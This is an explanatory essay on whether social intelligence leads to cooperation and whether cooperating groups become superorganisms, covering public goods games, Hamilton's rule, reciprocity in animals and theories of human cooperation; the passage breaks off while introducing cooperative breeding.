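# Whether social intelligence leads to cooperation for a common good, and whether cooperating groups can become superorganisms

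## What is being asked, and why does cooperation need explaining?

Many animals live in groups, and some, humans above all, are good at reading, predicting and influencing one another. Does that ability lead them to work together for the benefit of all? And can a group that works together closely enough become something like a single organism? Philosophers and sociologists have long argued over both questions, and evolutionary biologists and behavioural economists now study them with models and experiments. The answers are easy to confuse, partly because the ordinary words for the subject have several meanings.

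### The terms

Social intelligence is the ability to recognise, predict, learn from and influence other individuals. A poker player uses it to infer from a rival's hesitation that the rival holds a weak hand, and a nurse uses it to notice that a silent patient is frightened. In humans a large part of it is theory of mind, the ability to represent what someone else wants, knows or believes. The definition doesn't specify what the ability is used for, and confidence tricksters need plenty of it too.

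Biologists define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that evolved, or persists, at least partly because of that benefit. Dung beetles feed on elephant dung, but elephants did not evolve to feed beetles, so this is not cooperation. Many bacteria release enzymes and other molecules that neighbouring cells can use, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The philosophy of social evolution* (2017), treats this as the most common kind of cooperation. He reserves the term biological altruism for behaviour that lowers the actor's chances of reproducing and raises another's. One of his examples is the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*. At the end of each day, some workers seal the nest entrance from the outside, which keeps out predators but leaves those workers to die in the cold. Much human cooperation is not altruistic in this sense. For example, a gift to charity costs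 money, but it may also make the giver more attractive to a partner.

A public good is a benefit that every member of a group enjoys, whether or not they helped produce it. A free rider is someone who takes the benefit but leaves others to produce it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) gives the example of an orderly queue. Anyone can get served sooner by pushing in while the others wait their turn. Once others start pushing in, waiting politely is an even worse choice. When everybody pushes, people are served no earlier on average, and the wait is more unpleasant for everyone.

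A common good is an outcome that benefits everyone affected, whereas a public good may benefit only a particular group. If the firms in an industry agree to keep prices high, the high price is a public good among the firms, since even a firm that quietly undercuts the others profits from it, but it harms their customers. The term "common good" is therefore unclear until one names the group. Political philosophers often use it more narrowly. In *The Common Good*, Hussain and Kohn (2024) use it for facilities, such as roads, public parks and courts, that a community's members provide for one another because they owe each other care for certain shared interests.

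Eusociality is colony life with shared care of the young, overlapping adult generations and some members that do not normally reproduce. Ants, termites, honeybees and naked mole-rats live this way. "Superorganism" is a stricter term for a group of organisms so integrated, and with so little internal conflict, that it acts and undergoes selection much as a single organism does.

The usual example of a superorganism is an ant colony, and *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism* (O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks, 2015) shows why. The researchers imitated a predator by removing ants from colonies of the house-hunting species *Temnothorax albipennis*. When they took ants from inside the nest, the colony evacuated. When they took ants from the outer edge of the area that scouts were exploring, the colony drew back into the nest. An animal might respond in roughly the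 same way, fleeing if its body is wounded but pulling back a limb if the limb is nipped. But a well-drilled platoon could do something similar, so coordination alone cannot make a group a superorganism.

Eusociality is also not enough to make a colony a superorganism. Female paper wasps (*Polistes*) live in colonies with helpers, yet they fight, sometimes dangerously, over who lays the eggs. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) quotes two biologists who said that if such a colony is an organism, it is one with "the various body parts elbowing and kneeing each other aside".

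### A game in which understanding does not help

A small game that Fehr and Gächter ran in a laboratory contains the whole difficulty. Four anonymous players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter then in effect multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whoever put the tokens in. Since 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4, every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, including the one who gave it. If $g_i$ is what player $i$ gives, that player ends with

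$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).$$

If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody gives, each ends with the original 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the three contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. The full set of cases, for players who give all or nothing, looks like this:

| Other players who give everything | A player who keeps all 20 ends with | A player who gives all 20 ends with |
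|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

Keeping the tokens pays exactly 12 more in every row. For each token put in the pot, the giver gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, although the group as a whole gets back 1.6. Giving nothing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. The same conflict arises whenever a token returns less than 1 to each member but more than 1 to the group as a whole.

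The temptation looks larger still if one compares players with each other instead of comparing one player's options. The lone free rider gains 12 by not giving, but finishes 20 ahead of the contributors. CORE Econ's *Experiment 1 Public goods game*, a classroom version with the same numbers, has an example of this second gap: when the pot holds 60 tokens, someone who put in 15 earns 29 and someone who put in 5 earns 39. This gap matters when people copy whoever did best in their group, or when the payoffs are offspring and not money. Free riders then become more common than the contributors beside them, and nobody has to reason about anything. (A group of contributors still does better than a group of free riders, 32 against 20, so the outcome can change if groups compete.)

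The players face the same trap even if all four understand the game perfectly and know that the others do too. Each can see that 32 is better than 20, but also that keeping the tokens earns 12 more whatever the others do. Social intelligence helps a player predict what the others will do, but a correct prediction doesn't change which choice earns more. A sincere promise from the other three doesn't change it either, because if they honor it, the player gets 44 by keeping the tokens and 32 by contributing them.

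Playing a known number of rounds does not sustain cooperation either, at least among players who care only about their own money and know this of each other. In the tenth and last round, there is no later round to influence, so everyone keeps everything. Contributing in the ninth round therefore cannot change what happens in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Real players do not follow this reasoning so strictly. In Fehr and Gächter's sessions where players could not punish each other, contributions fell to very low levels by the end, when between 53 and 75 percent of players gave nothing and the rest gave little.

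Removing the temptation requires changing either what the players want or what their choices bring them. A player who gives a token loses 0.6 tokens, and the other three players gain 1.2 between them. So a player who valued someone else's token at more than half of their own would give everything. Hamilton's rule, the condition under which helping relatives can spread by natural selection, has the same form. Fining free riders, or having partners who return favours later, changes the payoffs instead. Knowing what other people want is different from caring whether they get it, and in this game only caring makes a player value giving more.

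The game can't show that social intelligence fails to produce cooperation, though, because Fehr and Gächter designed it to shut social intelligence out. Players never learned who the others were, and when they could see individual contributions, the screen listed the other three players in random order, so nobody could earn a reputation from one round to the next. Outside the laboratory people talk, remember, gossip and choose their partners, and a clever social animal might cooperate because it is good at those things. The game does rule out the simpler idea that seeing the benefit of cooperation is enough to bring it about.

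### Where the superorganism comes from

The comparison between a society and a living body is much older than evolutionary biology. Plato matched the classes of his ideal city to the faculties of the mind, and Hobbes pictured the state as a giant made of men. In 1860 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer complained in *The Social Organism* that both had treated society as something people build, like a machine, while he believed that it grows.

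Spencer found four similarities between societies and organisms. Both start small and grow, both become more complex as they do, their parts come to depend on one another, and the whole outlives its units. He also listed four differences, including that societies have no fixed outward form, that their members do not make up a continuous mass, and that those members can move about. He thought he could explain away most of these differences, since some simple plants and animals are also shapeless or scattered.

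Spencer considered the remaining difference perhaps the most important. In an animal, only one special tissue feels, and the other parts rightly serve it, whereas every member of a society feels and the community has no "corporate consciousness" of its own. He concluded that it is wrong to sacrifice citizens for some supposed benefit of the state. This moral point would hold even if a human society met every biological test of an organism.

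In *The Principles of Sociology*, Spencer described the division of labour among ants, bees and termites, but denied that their colonies were true societies because each "is in reality a large family". Boomsma and Gawne have since argued that colonies with permanently distinct queens and workers could arise only where the parents mated strictly with one partner, which makes the offspring as closely related as possible. On their account, the family tie that led Spencer to exclude these insects was necessary for their colonies to become superorganisms.

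The biological version of the idea owes most to the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a lecture he gave at Woods Hole in August 1910 and published the next year, he argued that the colony is "a true organism and not merely the analogue of the person". He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities directed at feeding itself, producing offspring, and protecting itself and its offspring. An ant colony does all of this as a unit, and it resists merging with other colonies. Its queen and the young males and females correspond to the germ line, the cells that produce the next generation, and its workers and soldiers to the rest of the body.

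A colony can even partly repair itself. If someone removes all the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough stored fat will rear another brood. If someone removes the queen, a worker will often begin to lay eggs, though Wheeler admitted that this repair is incomplete, since the worker has not mated and cannot produce new workers or queens. Nobody directs any of this, and Wheeler called the arrangement "a kind of communistic anarchy". He also put human society last on his list of real organisms, but gave no argument for it there.

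Sources disagree about the origin of the word "superorganism". Wenseleers (2009), in *The Superorganism Revisited*, dates its use for insect colonies to Wheeler's 1911 essay, but Wheeler wrote only of organisms in that essay and took up "superorganism" in the 1920s. Boomsma and Gawne say Spencer coined the word in 1885. The science writer Ferris Jabr, in *Gaia Complex*, follows the Oxford English Dictionary, which gives the first use to William Edward Hearn, a legal and economic writer of the late nineteenth century. Spencer did write of "super-organic" evolution, meaning processes involving the coordinated actions of many individuals, and perhaps the two accounts differ only over whether the adjective counts. Jabr also rejects a popular story that the geologist James Hutton invented the word in the eighteenth century to describe the Earth. He traces the error to James Lovelock, who proposed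 that the Earth is a single self-regulating system and who seems to have mistaken a later writer's comment on Hutton for Hutton's own words.

According to Wenseleers, the superorganism concept fell largely into disrepute in the 1970s and 1980s, when biologists found that workers often manipulate reproduction for their own benefit at the colony's expense. Many biologists have since made the absence of such conflict part of the definition of a superorganism. Boomsma and Gawne disagree and would return to Wheeler's criterion of physically distinct queens and workers.

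### Four claims that need separate tests

Together, these ideas make an attractive story with four separate claims: social animals cooperate because they have grown cleverer, their cooperation benefits everyone, the group becomes wiser than its members, and the group eventually becomes an organism of a higher order. Any of these claims could be false while the others were true.

1. Social intelligence produces cooperation. Cooperation certainly does not require it. When food runs short, single-celled amoebas of the species *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a slug, crawl towards heat and light and build a stalk with spores at its tip. About a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk, as Birch describes, and there is not a brain among them. The doubt is over what intelligence adds. Being better at reading others might make unrelated animals readier to help, or it might only make them better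 at free riding unnoticed.

2. Cooperation serves a common good. Birch suggests that at some point human bands stopped attacking their neighbours on sight, as chimpanzees still do, and so could combine into tribes of thousands. Those tribes then often went to war with one another, and each side needed a remarkable amount of cooperation to do it.

3. Cooperating groups think better than individuals. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members do alone, and Krause (2026), in *Collective Intelligence*, reports that in other animals group decisions usually beat individual ones, while in humans they do not always. His best-known human case involves no cooperation whatever. Francis Galton collected separate guesses of an ox's weight from about 800 people, and the median was within 1 percent of the truth. Had they discussed it first, they might have done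 worse, because social influence can destroy the independence on which such accuracy depends.

4. Such groups can become individuals in their own right. Biologists call a change of this kind an evolutionary transition in individuality, and it has plainly happened to cells. An animal's body is a group of cells that normally descend from one fertilised egg, and Birch explains their cooperation mainly by the fact that they are almost genetically identical. Thinking had no part in it, since plants made the same change. Human societies consist largely of people who are not close relatives and most of whom can have children of their own, which makes them a much harder case than either a body or an ant colony.

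## How can it pay to help someone who is not a relative?

Helping relatives is easier to explain. In 1955 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane did so with an example that Birch quotes. In Haldane's example, a rare gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, with a one in ten chance of drowning. On average, ten children are saved for each rescuer who drowns. If they are the rescuers' own children or siblings, about half of them carry the gene, so five copies survive for every copy lost. For nephews and grandchildren the figure is two and a half. For first cousins it is barely more than one, and for a first cousin's child it is less than one.

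In 1964 W. D. Hamilton, then a graduate student in London, published a general version of this reasoning. Under Hamilton's rule, a helping trait spreads by natural selection when

$$rb > c.$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and $b$ is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, $r$, measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than two individuals drawn at random from the population. It is 1 between clones, 1/2 between full siblings, 1/8 between first cousins and 0 between random strangers. Helpers don't need to calculate any of this. Haldane had twice pulled people out of the water without stopping to calculate, and he thought a gene for such rescues could spread in small communities, where the person in the water was probably a relative.

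Between strangers, $r$ is 0, so the rule becomes $0 > c$. Help can then spread only if $c$ is negative, meaning that the helper has more offspring over its lifetime than it would have had without helping. West, Dewar and colleagues call this a direct benefit in *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of cooperation*. Reciprocity, reputation, partner choice and shared stakes all work by benefiting the helper. Population structure and competition between groups instead put helpers among other helpers, which makes $r$ positive even where nobody recognises a family tie.

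### Five conditions

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) calculated how large the benefit of helping must be, relative to its cost, for cooperation to evolve by each of five mechanisms. He compared cooperators, who give someone else a benefit $b$ at a cost $c$ to themselves, with defectors, who accept help and give none. Here $c$ is the cost of a single act, so a reciprocator can bear it and still have a net gain over a lifetime. The table applies each rule to a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3.

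| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the new symbol | With cost 1 and benefit 3 | What the helper must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | $r > c/b$ | $r$: relatedness | $r$ above 1/3, so full siblings (1/2) but not half-siblings (1/4) | Nothing if neighbours are usually family, otherwise recognise kin |
| Direct reciprocity | $w > c/b$ | $w$: chance that the same two meet again | $w$ above 1/3, or more than 1.5 meetings on average | Recognise partners and remember how they behaved |
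| Indirect reciprocity | $q > c/b$ | $q$: chance of knowing someone's reputation | $q$ above 1/3 | Watch others or hear gossip, and remember it |
| Network reciprocity | $b/c > k$ | $k$: average number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours | Nothing |
| Group selection | $b/c > 1 + n/m$ | $n$: largest group size; $m$: number of groups | $n$ less than twice $m$ | Nothing |

### Returning favours

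Trivers (1971) argued in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* that natural selection could favour making sacrifices to help non-relatives if it also worked against cheats who never returned the help. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in effect a two-player public goods game. Each player can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If both help, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. In a single round, a player always scores higher by refusing, whatever the other does.

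Helping a non-relative can benefit the helper when the two meet repeatedly, because each can make its help depend on what the other did before. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the simplest strategy, tit-for-tat, won both. It helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod and Hamilton applied the idea to animals in 1981.

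Suppose $w$ is 1/2, so that a pair meets twice on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 a round, or 4 in all, while a defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If $w$ is 1/5, a pair meets 1.25 times on average, so two tit-for-tat players earn 2.5 each, less than the defector's 3. The two strategies earn the same against a tit-for-tat player when $w$ is 1/3.

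That condition only guarantees that reciprocators can resist defectors once they are common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 to each partner and gets nothing back, so universal refusal is also stable, however often the pairs meet. With these numbers, $w$ must exceed 0.6 for a single reciprocator's descendants to have a better than random chance of taking over a population. Mistakes also disrupt cooperation, because when one tit-for-tat player accidentally fails to help, the other retaliates, and the two then keep retaliating in turn. A more forgiving version ends this cycle by overlooking a refusal with probability $1 - c/b$, which is two-thirds here.

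### How often do animals repay one another?

*Do pet dogs reciprocate the receipt of food from familiar and unfamiliar conspecifics?* (2024) lists the mental abilities that researchers thought reciprocity required: recognising individuals, telling quantities apart, weighing later rewards against present ones, and remembering past encounters. If reciprocity is that demanding, it should be rare or absent in animals other than humans.

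Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, trace much of the disagreement about animals to the assumption that reciprocity takes heavy computation. Researchers who accept it conclude that other species virtually never reciprocate, while those who allow for simpler mechanisms find reciprocity everywhere. Schweinfurth and Call side with the second group, pointing out that an animal might keep only a rough impression of how a partner behaved last time, or might help the companions it has come to like. Plants and the fungi on their roots exchange goods without any mental processing. Only adult humans seem to keep exact track of what they give and receive, and even they seldom do so with friends.

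The cleanest experiments are on Norway rats. One rat moves a platform that brings food to a second rat, and up to six days later the two swap places. Rats give more to partners that fed them than to partners that did not. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), each rat met four partners on four consecutive days, some helpful and some not, and on the fifth day it could feed one of them. The amount it gave closely matched what that partner had given, so the rats had apparently remembered what each partner gave. Schweinfurth and Call had reported no such matching in earlier experiments, and they thought a rat's impression of the last encounter was enough to explain its behaviour.

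In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* (Rutte and Taborsky, 2007), female rats pulled a stick to feed a stranger more often if other rats had helped them. An animal that follows the rule "help anyone after being helped" doesn't need to recognise individuals. Females still give over 20 percent more to a partner they already know, and males do not follow the rule.

Vampire bats die within two or three days without a blood meal, and a bat that has fed can regurgitate blood for one that has not. Researchers took individual bats out of a captive colony, kept them unfed for a day and returned them. The hungry bats got blood mostly from bats they had fed in the past, and past donations were a better predictor of who would give blood than relatedness was.

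Some reciprocity may be too slow for ordinary studies to detect. For *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) followed superb starlings in Kenya for 20 years. These birds breed in groups of 7 to 60, and up to 16 non-breeding helpers bring food to a nest and defend it. Average relatedness within a group is only 0.08, and although the birds favour relatives, resident males gave 62 percent of their help to non-relatives. Most birds switched between breeding and helping during their lives, so they could repay one another. The researchers could have seen repayment in 528 pairs and saw it in 142, with an average of 272 days between help given and help received. After allowing for kinship, birds in reciprocating pairs helped at 2.7 times the rate of others.

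The starling result is a correlation, because nobody prevented one bird from helping to see whether its partner would then stop too. Two birds that simply preferred each other would produce a similar record. *Precise time-matching in chimpanzee allogrooming does not occur after a short delay* (2018) describes a broader objection from sceptics, that most animal cooperation may benefit both sides at once, so neither has to return a favour later. West and colleagues accept that direct benefits occur within species, but think they matter less than kinship and mostly accompany acts that take little effort, such as grooming. Feeding another bird's chicks is not obviously such an act. Still, after more than 40 years of work, the three best-studied cases of reciprocity that Schweinfurth and Call could offer were the rat, the vampire bat and the brown capuchin monkey, and critics have disputed all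 three.

Theorists keep finding simpler conditions under which cooperation between non-relatives can evolve. *Cooperation can evolve even without kinship or complex rules of reciprocity* (Hayadan, 2026, in Hebrew) describes a model by researchers at the Hebrew University and Rutgers University. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can take hold if individuals merely recognise each opponent and respond differently to each. But recognising opponents is itself part of social intelligence.

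### Reputation and the choice of partners

People often help someone who will never be able to return the favour. Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund explained this with indirect reciprocity, in which a third party rewards the helper. In their models, each individual has a score that rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and others check the score before deciding whether to help it. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3. Two cooperators who help each other then earn 2 each, while a defector earns 3 from every cooperator who doesn't know its reputation. Among cooperators, the defector averages 2.25 if a quarter of reputations are known, which is more than the cooperators earn, but only 1.5 if half are known.

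The score is flawed because refusing to help a defector damages one's own reputation. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated how rules for judging others evolve, and a simple rule won. Under this rule, helping a good individual or refusing a bad one earns a good reputation, while refusing a good individual or helping a bad one earns a bad reputation. An observer has to know who was helped or refused and what reputation that individual had, which is far more than a rat needs to know to remember who fed it.

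The difficulty is greater still, because the condition $q > c/b$ assumes that everyone who knows a reputation agrees on it. In 2006 Nowak noted that nobody had yet solved the realistic case in which people hold different private opinions. Language helps, since gossip can spread a reputation to people who saw nothing. Rutte and Taborsky wrote in 2007 that researchers had found indirect reciprocity only in humans. It does seem to matter among humans. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) describes studies in which reciprocity and reputation are about as important as kinship in predicting who helps whom.

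A good reputation also attracts partners. Someone who gets a bad deal can leave instead of retaliating, so an individual who never helps ends up with the partners nobody else wanted. Nowak has no rule for partner choice, but if helping raises the chance of getting a helpful partner by more than 1/3, the expected gain exceeds the cost of 1. Individuals must be able to compare partners, or at least notice bad treatment and leave, and other partners must be available.

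The starlings seem to choose which non-relatives they help. Earl and colleagues shuffled the records of help to non-relatives 5,000 times within each group, nest and day to see what indiscriminate helping would look like. In the real records, the birds concentrated their help on particular unrelated breeders much more than in the shuffled ones. It is less clear why they preferred those breeders.

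### Help that pays for itself

Sometimes a helper gains because the recipient does well. Starlings survive better in larger groups, for instance, so a bird that helps raise a stranger's chicks also adds to the group that protects it. Some bacteria live inside an insect and can reproduce only if the insect does, which gives them an even larger stake in its success. In the public goods game, each token returned 0.4 to its giver. For these helpers the return is above 1, so a free rider would lose by not helping. Helping because of a shared stake requires no memory or recognition. A shared stake can't be the whole explanation for the starlings, however, because a bird that only wanted a bigger group would have no reason to prefer particular breeders.

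Selfish behaviour that helps another animal can easily be mistaken for reciprocity. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish. Trivers used cleaning as one of his three examples of reciprocal altruism, along with birds' alarm calls and human favours. The lecture notes *Cooperation and Reciprocal Altruism*, from the University of Maryland, instead class it as a by-product of selfish behaviour. The cleaner gets a meal by removing a parasite, so it doesn't need the larger fish to return the favour.

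The basic trade doesn't explain why the larger fish usually doesn't eat the cleaner at the end of a session. Perhaps it refrains because a living cleaner will be useful again. Cleaner wrasse also like to bite off their clients' protective mucus, and a client that has been bitten may go to another cleaner next time if one is within reach. This is called partner choice, and it requires little more of the client than remembering where it was bitten.

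### Staying near other helpers

Bacteria need even less to cooperate, although free riders can exploit the molecules they release. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of infections, secretes enzymes that digest proteins and molecules that capture iron. West and colleagues describe an experiment in which all the mice infected with this bacterium died within three days, but half survived if the researchers also infected them with a strain that did not cooperate.

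Producers persist partly because a bacterium's copies often stay nearby after it divides. The neighbours that benefit from its enzymes therefore tend to carry the same genes, so $r$ is high although no cell recognises another, and bacteria mostly avoid the problem of helping non-relatives. Genetic evidence supports this explanation. Where some neighbours are not close relatives, part of the benefit goes to cells without the cooperative genes, so selection should remove harmful mutations from the cooperative genes less efficiently than from genes whose benefits stay inside the cell. Researchers found the expected excess of variation in the cooperative genes of both *P. aeruginosa* and *Bacillus subtilis*.

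Network reciprocity is a more abstract version of the same idea. Nowak places individuals at the points of a network, where each cooperator gives up $c$ per neighbour so that each neighbour receives $b$. When a random individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the gap with their offspring. Cooperators' offspring therefore settle beside cooperators, and the clusters that form can outgrow the defectors around them. This works better when individuals have fewer neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four, a benefit of 3 is not enough. The formula also assumes a large population in which the game makes only a small difference to reproduction.

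In Nowak's model of group selection, offspring join their parent's group. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group then dies out to make room. Defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. For cooperation to take over, the descendants of one cooperator must first fill its group, and that group must then replace all the others. Cooperators' disadvantage in the first step is proportional to $b + cn - c$, and their advantage in the second is proportional to $(b - c)(m - 1)$.

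With 10 groups of up to 10 members, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the handicap is 12 and the advantage is 18, so selection favours cooperation. With only 6 such groups, the advantage falls to 10 and selection no longer favours it. The condition in the table would wrongly predict cooperation in this second case, because it is an approximation for large numbers of groups. The fuller version replaces $m$ with $m - 2$, so with 6 groups the benefit must be above 3.5.

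### Is group selection a form of kin selection?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether group selection is a separate process or only kin selection calculated differently. Nowak's algebra supports the second view. If one sets $r = m/(m + n)$, his payoffs for group selection take the same form as his payoffs for kin selection. For 10 groups of 10, $r$ is 1/2, so $rb$ is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1. Selection therefore favors cooperation under Hamilton's rule, as it does in the group calculation.

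Birch argues more generally that if a behaviour lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and still spreads by natural selection, carriers of the gene for it must be receiving more help than average. This can happen when organisms live in groups, recognise their kin or stay near their birthplace. Reciprocity doesn't require this pattern, because the helper later recovers what it lost.

Nowak nevertheless listed group selection as a separate mechanism, and in 2010 he joined an attack on Hamilton's rule that focused on insect colonies. In his model, whole groups split and die out, which a family tree does not show. Supporters of group selection also object that a single sum of a trait's effects on fitness hides opposing effects, because selection works against the trait within groups but favours it between them. Some other theorists think both camps confuse ways of calculating selection with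 its causes. For them, the real question is why individuals who help also receive help, which in principle could even come from partners who are genetically unlike them.

Birch admits that the generality of Hamilton's rule limits what it can predict. In its exact form, $r$, $b$ and $c$ are averages over the whole population, and they can change as the trait spreads. The rule therefore gives the direction of selection at one moment, and predicting what happens next takes a detailed model. Some critics consider the rule useless for that reason, but Birch values it as a way of seeing what different models have in common. In Nowak's model, the two methods give the same condition for cooperation to spread, so one can use whichever is more convenient.

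They also agree that migration undermines cooperation. If a group accepts an average of $\mu$ newcomers during its lifetime, the requirement becomes $b/c > 1 + \mu + n/m$. With 10 groups of 10, one newcomer per group is enough to prevent selection from favoring cooperation when the benefit is three times the cost. In Hamilton's terms, newcomers lower the relatedness within each group. Since people in many societies marry into other groups, this is a serious obstacle to explaining human cooperation by genetic competition between groups. Newcomers can adopt local customs, though, so groups can remain culturally different even after their genetic differences disappear.

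## How might human social intelligence have led to cooperation beyond kin?

Reciprocity and reputation mostly depend on remembering and judging other individuals, which people do with little effort. Their ape ancestors presumably did less of it. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities came first and made wider cooperation possible, or cooperation came first and made them useful.

Hunter-gatherers today live in small bands of mostly unrelated people. According to *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans* (dos Santos and West, 2018), the earliest members of the genus *Homo* probably lived in smaller groups of closer kin. Hamilton's rule could explain why those early groups hunted together and shared meat. It is harder to explain why people kept sharing once most of their companions were unrelated.

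### Clever rivals

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) argued that apes need their intelligence mainly to deal with each other. Apes can solve hard reasoning problems in a laboratory, but their lives in the wild seem to demand little reasoning. The gorillas Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food, few predators and little to do but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn to do this by trial and error or by copying.

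A primate that lives in a group gains from keeping the group together, because the group protects and teaches the young. It also gains from outwitting the other members when food or mates are scarce. To do both, it has to predict companions who are also predicting it, as in chess. If the animals that outwit their companions leave more offspring, the population becomes cleverer, and each animal needs more intelligence to keep up. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet" and guessed that it would stop when social disputes took more time than the animals could spare.

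The competitive half of this idea became known as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, after a 1988 book edited by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. Byrne and Nadia Corp later found that primates deceive one another more often in species with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar put more weight on keeping track of relationships. His social brain hypothesis holds that living in larger bonded groups demands more of a primate's brain, and so selects for larger brains. He plotted group size against relative neocortex size across primates, extended the line to humans and arrived at a natural group size of about 150.

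The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Several studies have replicated the correlation, but *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* points out that most of them used the same brain data, and other studies found no significant relationship. With a larger sample of species, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters and that several measures of social life do not predict brain size after accounting for diet, body size and ancestry. Defenders of the hypothesis reply in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* that such studies tested what limits brain size, not what selects for it. A rich diet might make a large brain possible without being the reason a species needs one. The evidence from other animals also conflicts, since *Social fish have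 larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the hypothesis and *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* does not.

A correlation also cannot show whether large groups favour large brains or large brains make large groups manageable. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, therefore calculated what size of brain would evolve under different conditions. In their model, a female uses her skills to obtain energy, and some of that energy goes into growing and running the brain that holds the skills. She may face nature alone or with a partner, compete against another individual, or team up with a partner to compete against another pair. The mixture that best reproduced human brains and bodies was about 60 percent facing nature alone, 30 percent facing it with a partner, 10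 percent competition between pairs and almost no competition between individuals. When competition between individuals was common, the females evolved bodies smaller than real human ones, or stopped investing in growth altogether, because clever rivals made energy too hard to get.

This is strong evidence against the ratchet as the cause of large human brains, but only if the model represents rivalry properly. The psychologist David Geary doubted that it captured how hard group life is and called the conclusion "likely premature" (quoted in The Scientist's *What made human brains so big*). The model also leaves out rivalry for mates, which Humphrey thought was the most common cause of squabbles. In a later version of the model, reported in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), the large brain evolves for a different reason, as a by-product of selection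 on traits that determine fertility.

Even if Humphrey was right about brains, cleverer animals would not necessarily cooperate more. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested this in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* with populations of 50 small artificial neural networks that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 50,000 generations. The networks could gain or lose neurons by mutation, and each neuron reduced their fitness. A network needs more neurons to decide whom to help than to always refuse, so selection for intelligence was strongest while cooperation was spreading through a population of defectors.

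More intelligent populations nevertheless cooperated slightly less on average, with a correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and cooperation. Their level of cooperation also swung between greater extremes. Discriminating networks made cooperation common, and then networks that helped everyone became common. Defectors easily exploited these, as did cleverer cheats that helped at first and then stopped. In a milder game, where a player does better by doing all the work than by leaving it undone, intelligence raised cooperation by a barely measurable amount.

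### Partners in finding food

Michael Tomasello, an American psychologist known for comparing apes with children, traces human cooperation to the need for food rather than to rivalry. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) summarises his interdependence hypothesis, which has two steps. In the first, starting perhaps 2 million years ago, early humans came to depend on partners to get enough to eat. Ground-dwelling monkeys may have forced this change by eating the fruit that humans had relied on.

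Someone who can't eat without a partner has a stake in that partner's survival. People could also choose partners, and they avoided anyone who fought over the catch or took too much of it. The best-fed individuals were those who could agree on a goal, divide the work and communicate by pointing and mime. About 150,000 years ago, modern humans began to form cultural groups and to treat everyone in the group as a partner whose survival mattered to them. They used shared conventions, norms and institutions, including languages, to coordinate with people they barely knew.

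Tomasello's early humans needed to understand one another in order to work together, whereas Humphrey's primates needed to mainly to get the better of one another. The best evidence for Tomasello's view comes from experiments with children and apes. Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues found that children of about three shared rewards much more equally when they had worked together to get them, whereas chimpanzees let a partner have food equally often whether or not the partner had helped. Chimpanzees do help others, and they sometimes point to things they want from humans. But they don't point for each other, and they don't give extra help to a victim of harm, as young children do. Five-year-olds also adjust their behaviour to protect their reputation, which chimpanzees apparently do not.

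The experiments show a difference between the species, but they cannot show that foraging caused it. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera also concede that if sharing goals and attention evolved for adult foragers, it is odd that babies begin to do it at around nine months, many years before they could join a hunt. Tomasello first answered that adult skills take a long time to develop, but later judged this inadequate.

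### Help with the children

The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy explains the babies' cleverness by the way humans raise them. Other ape mothers rear their infants almost alone and are in nearly constant contact with them. In humans, fathers, grandparents and other people provide about half of the care after early infancy, on average across many cultures. Biologists call this shared care cooperative breeding.

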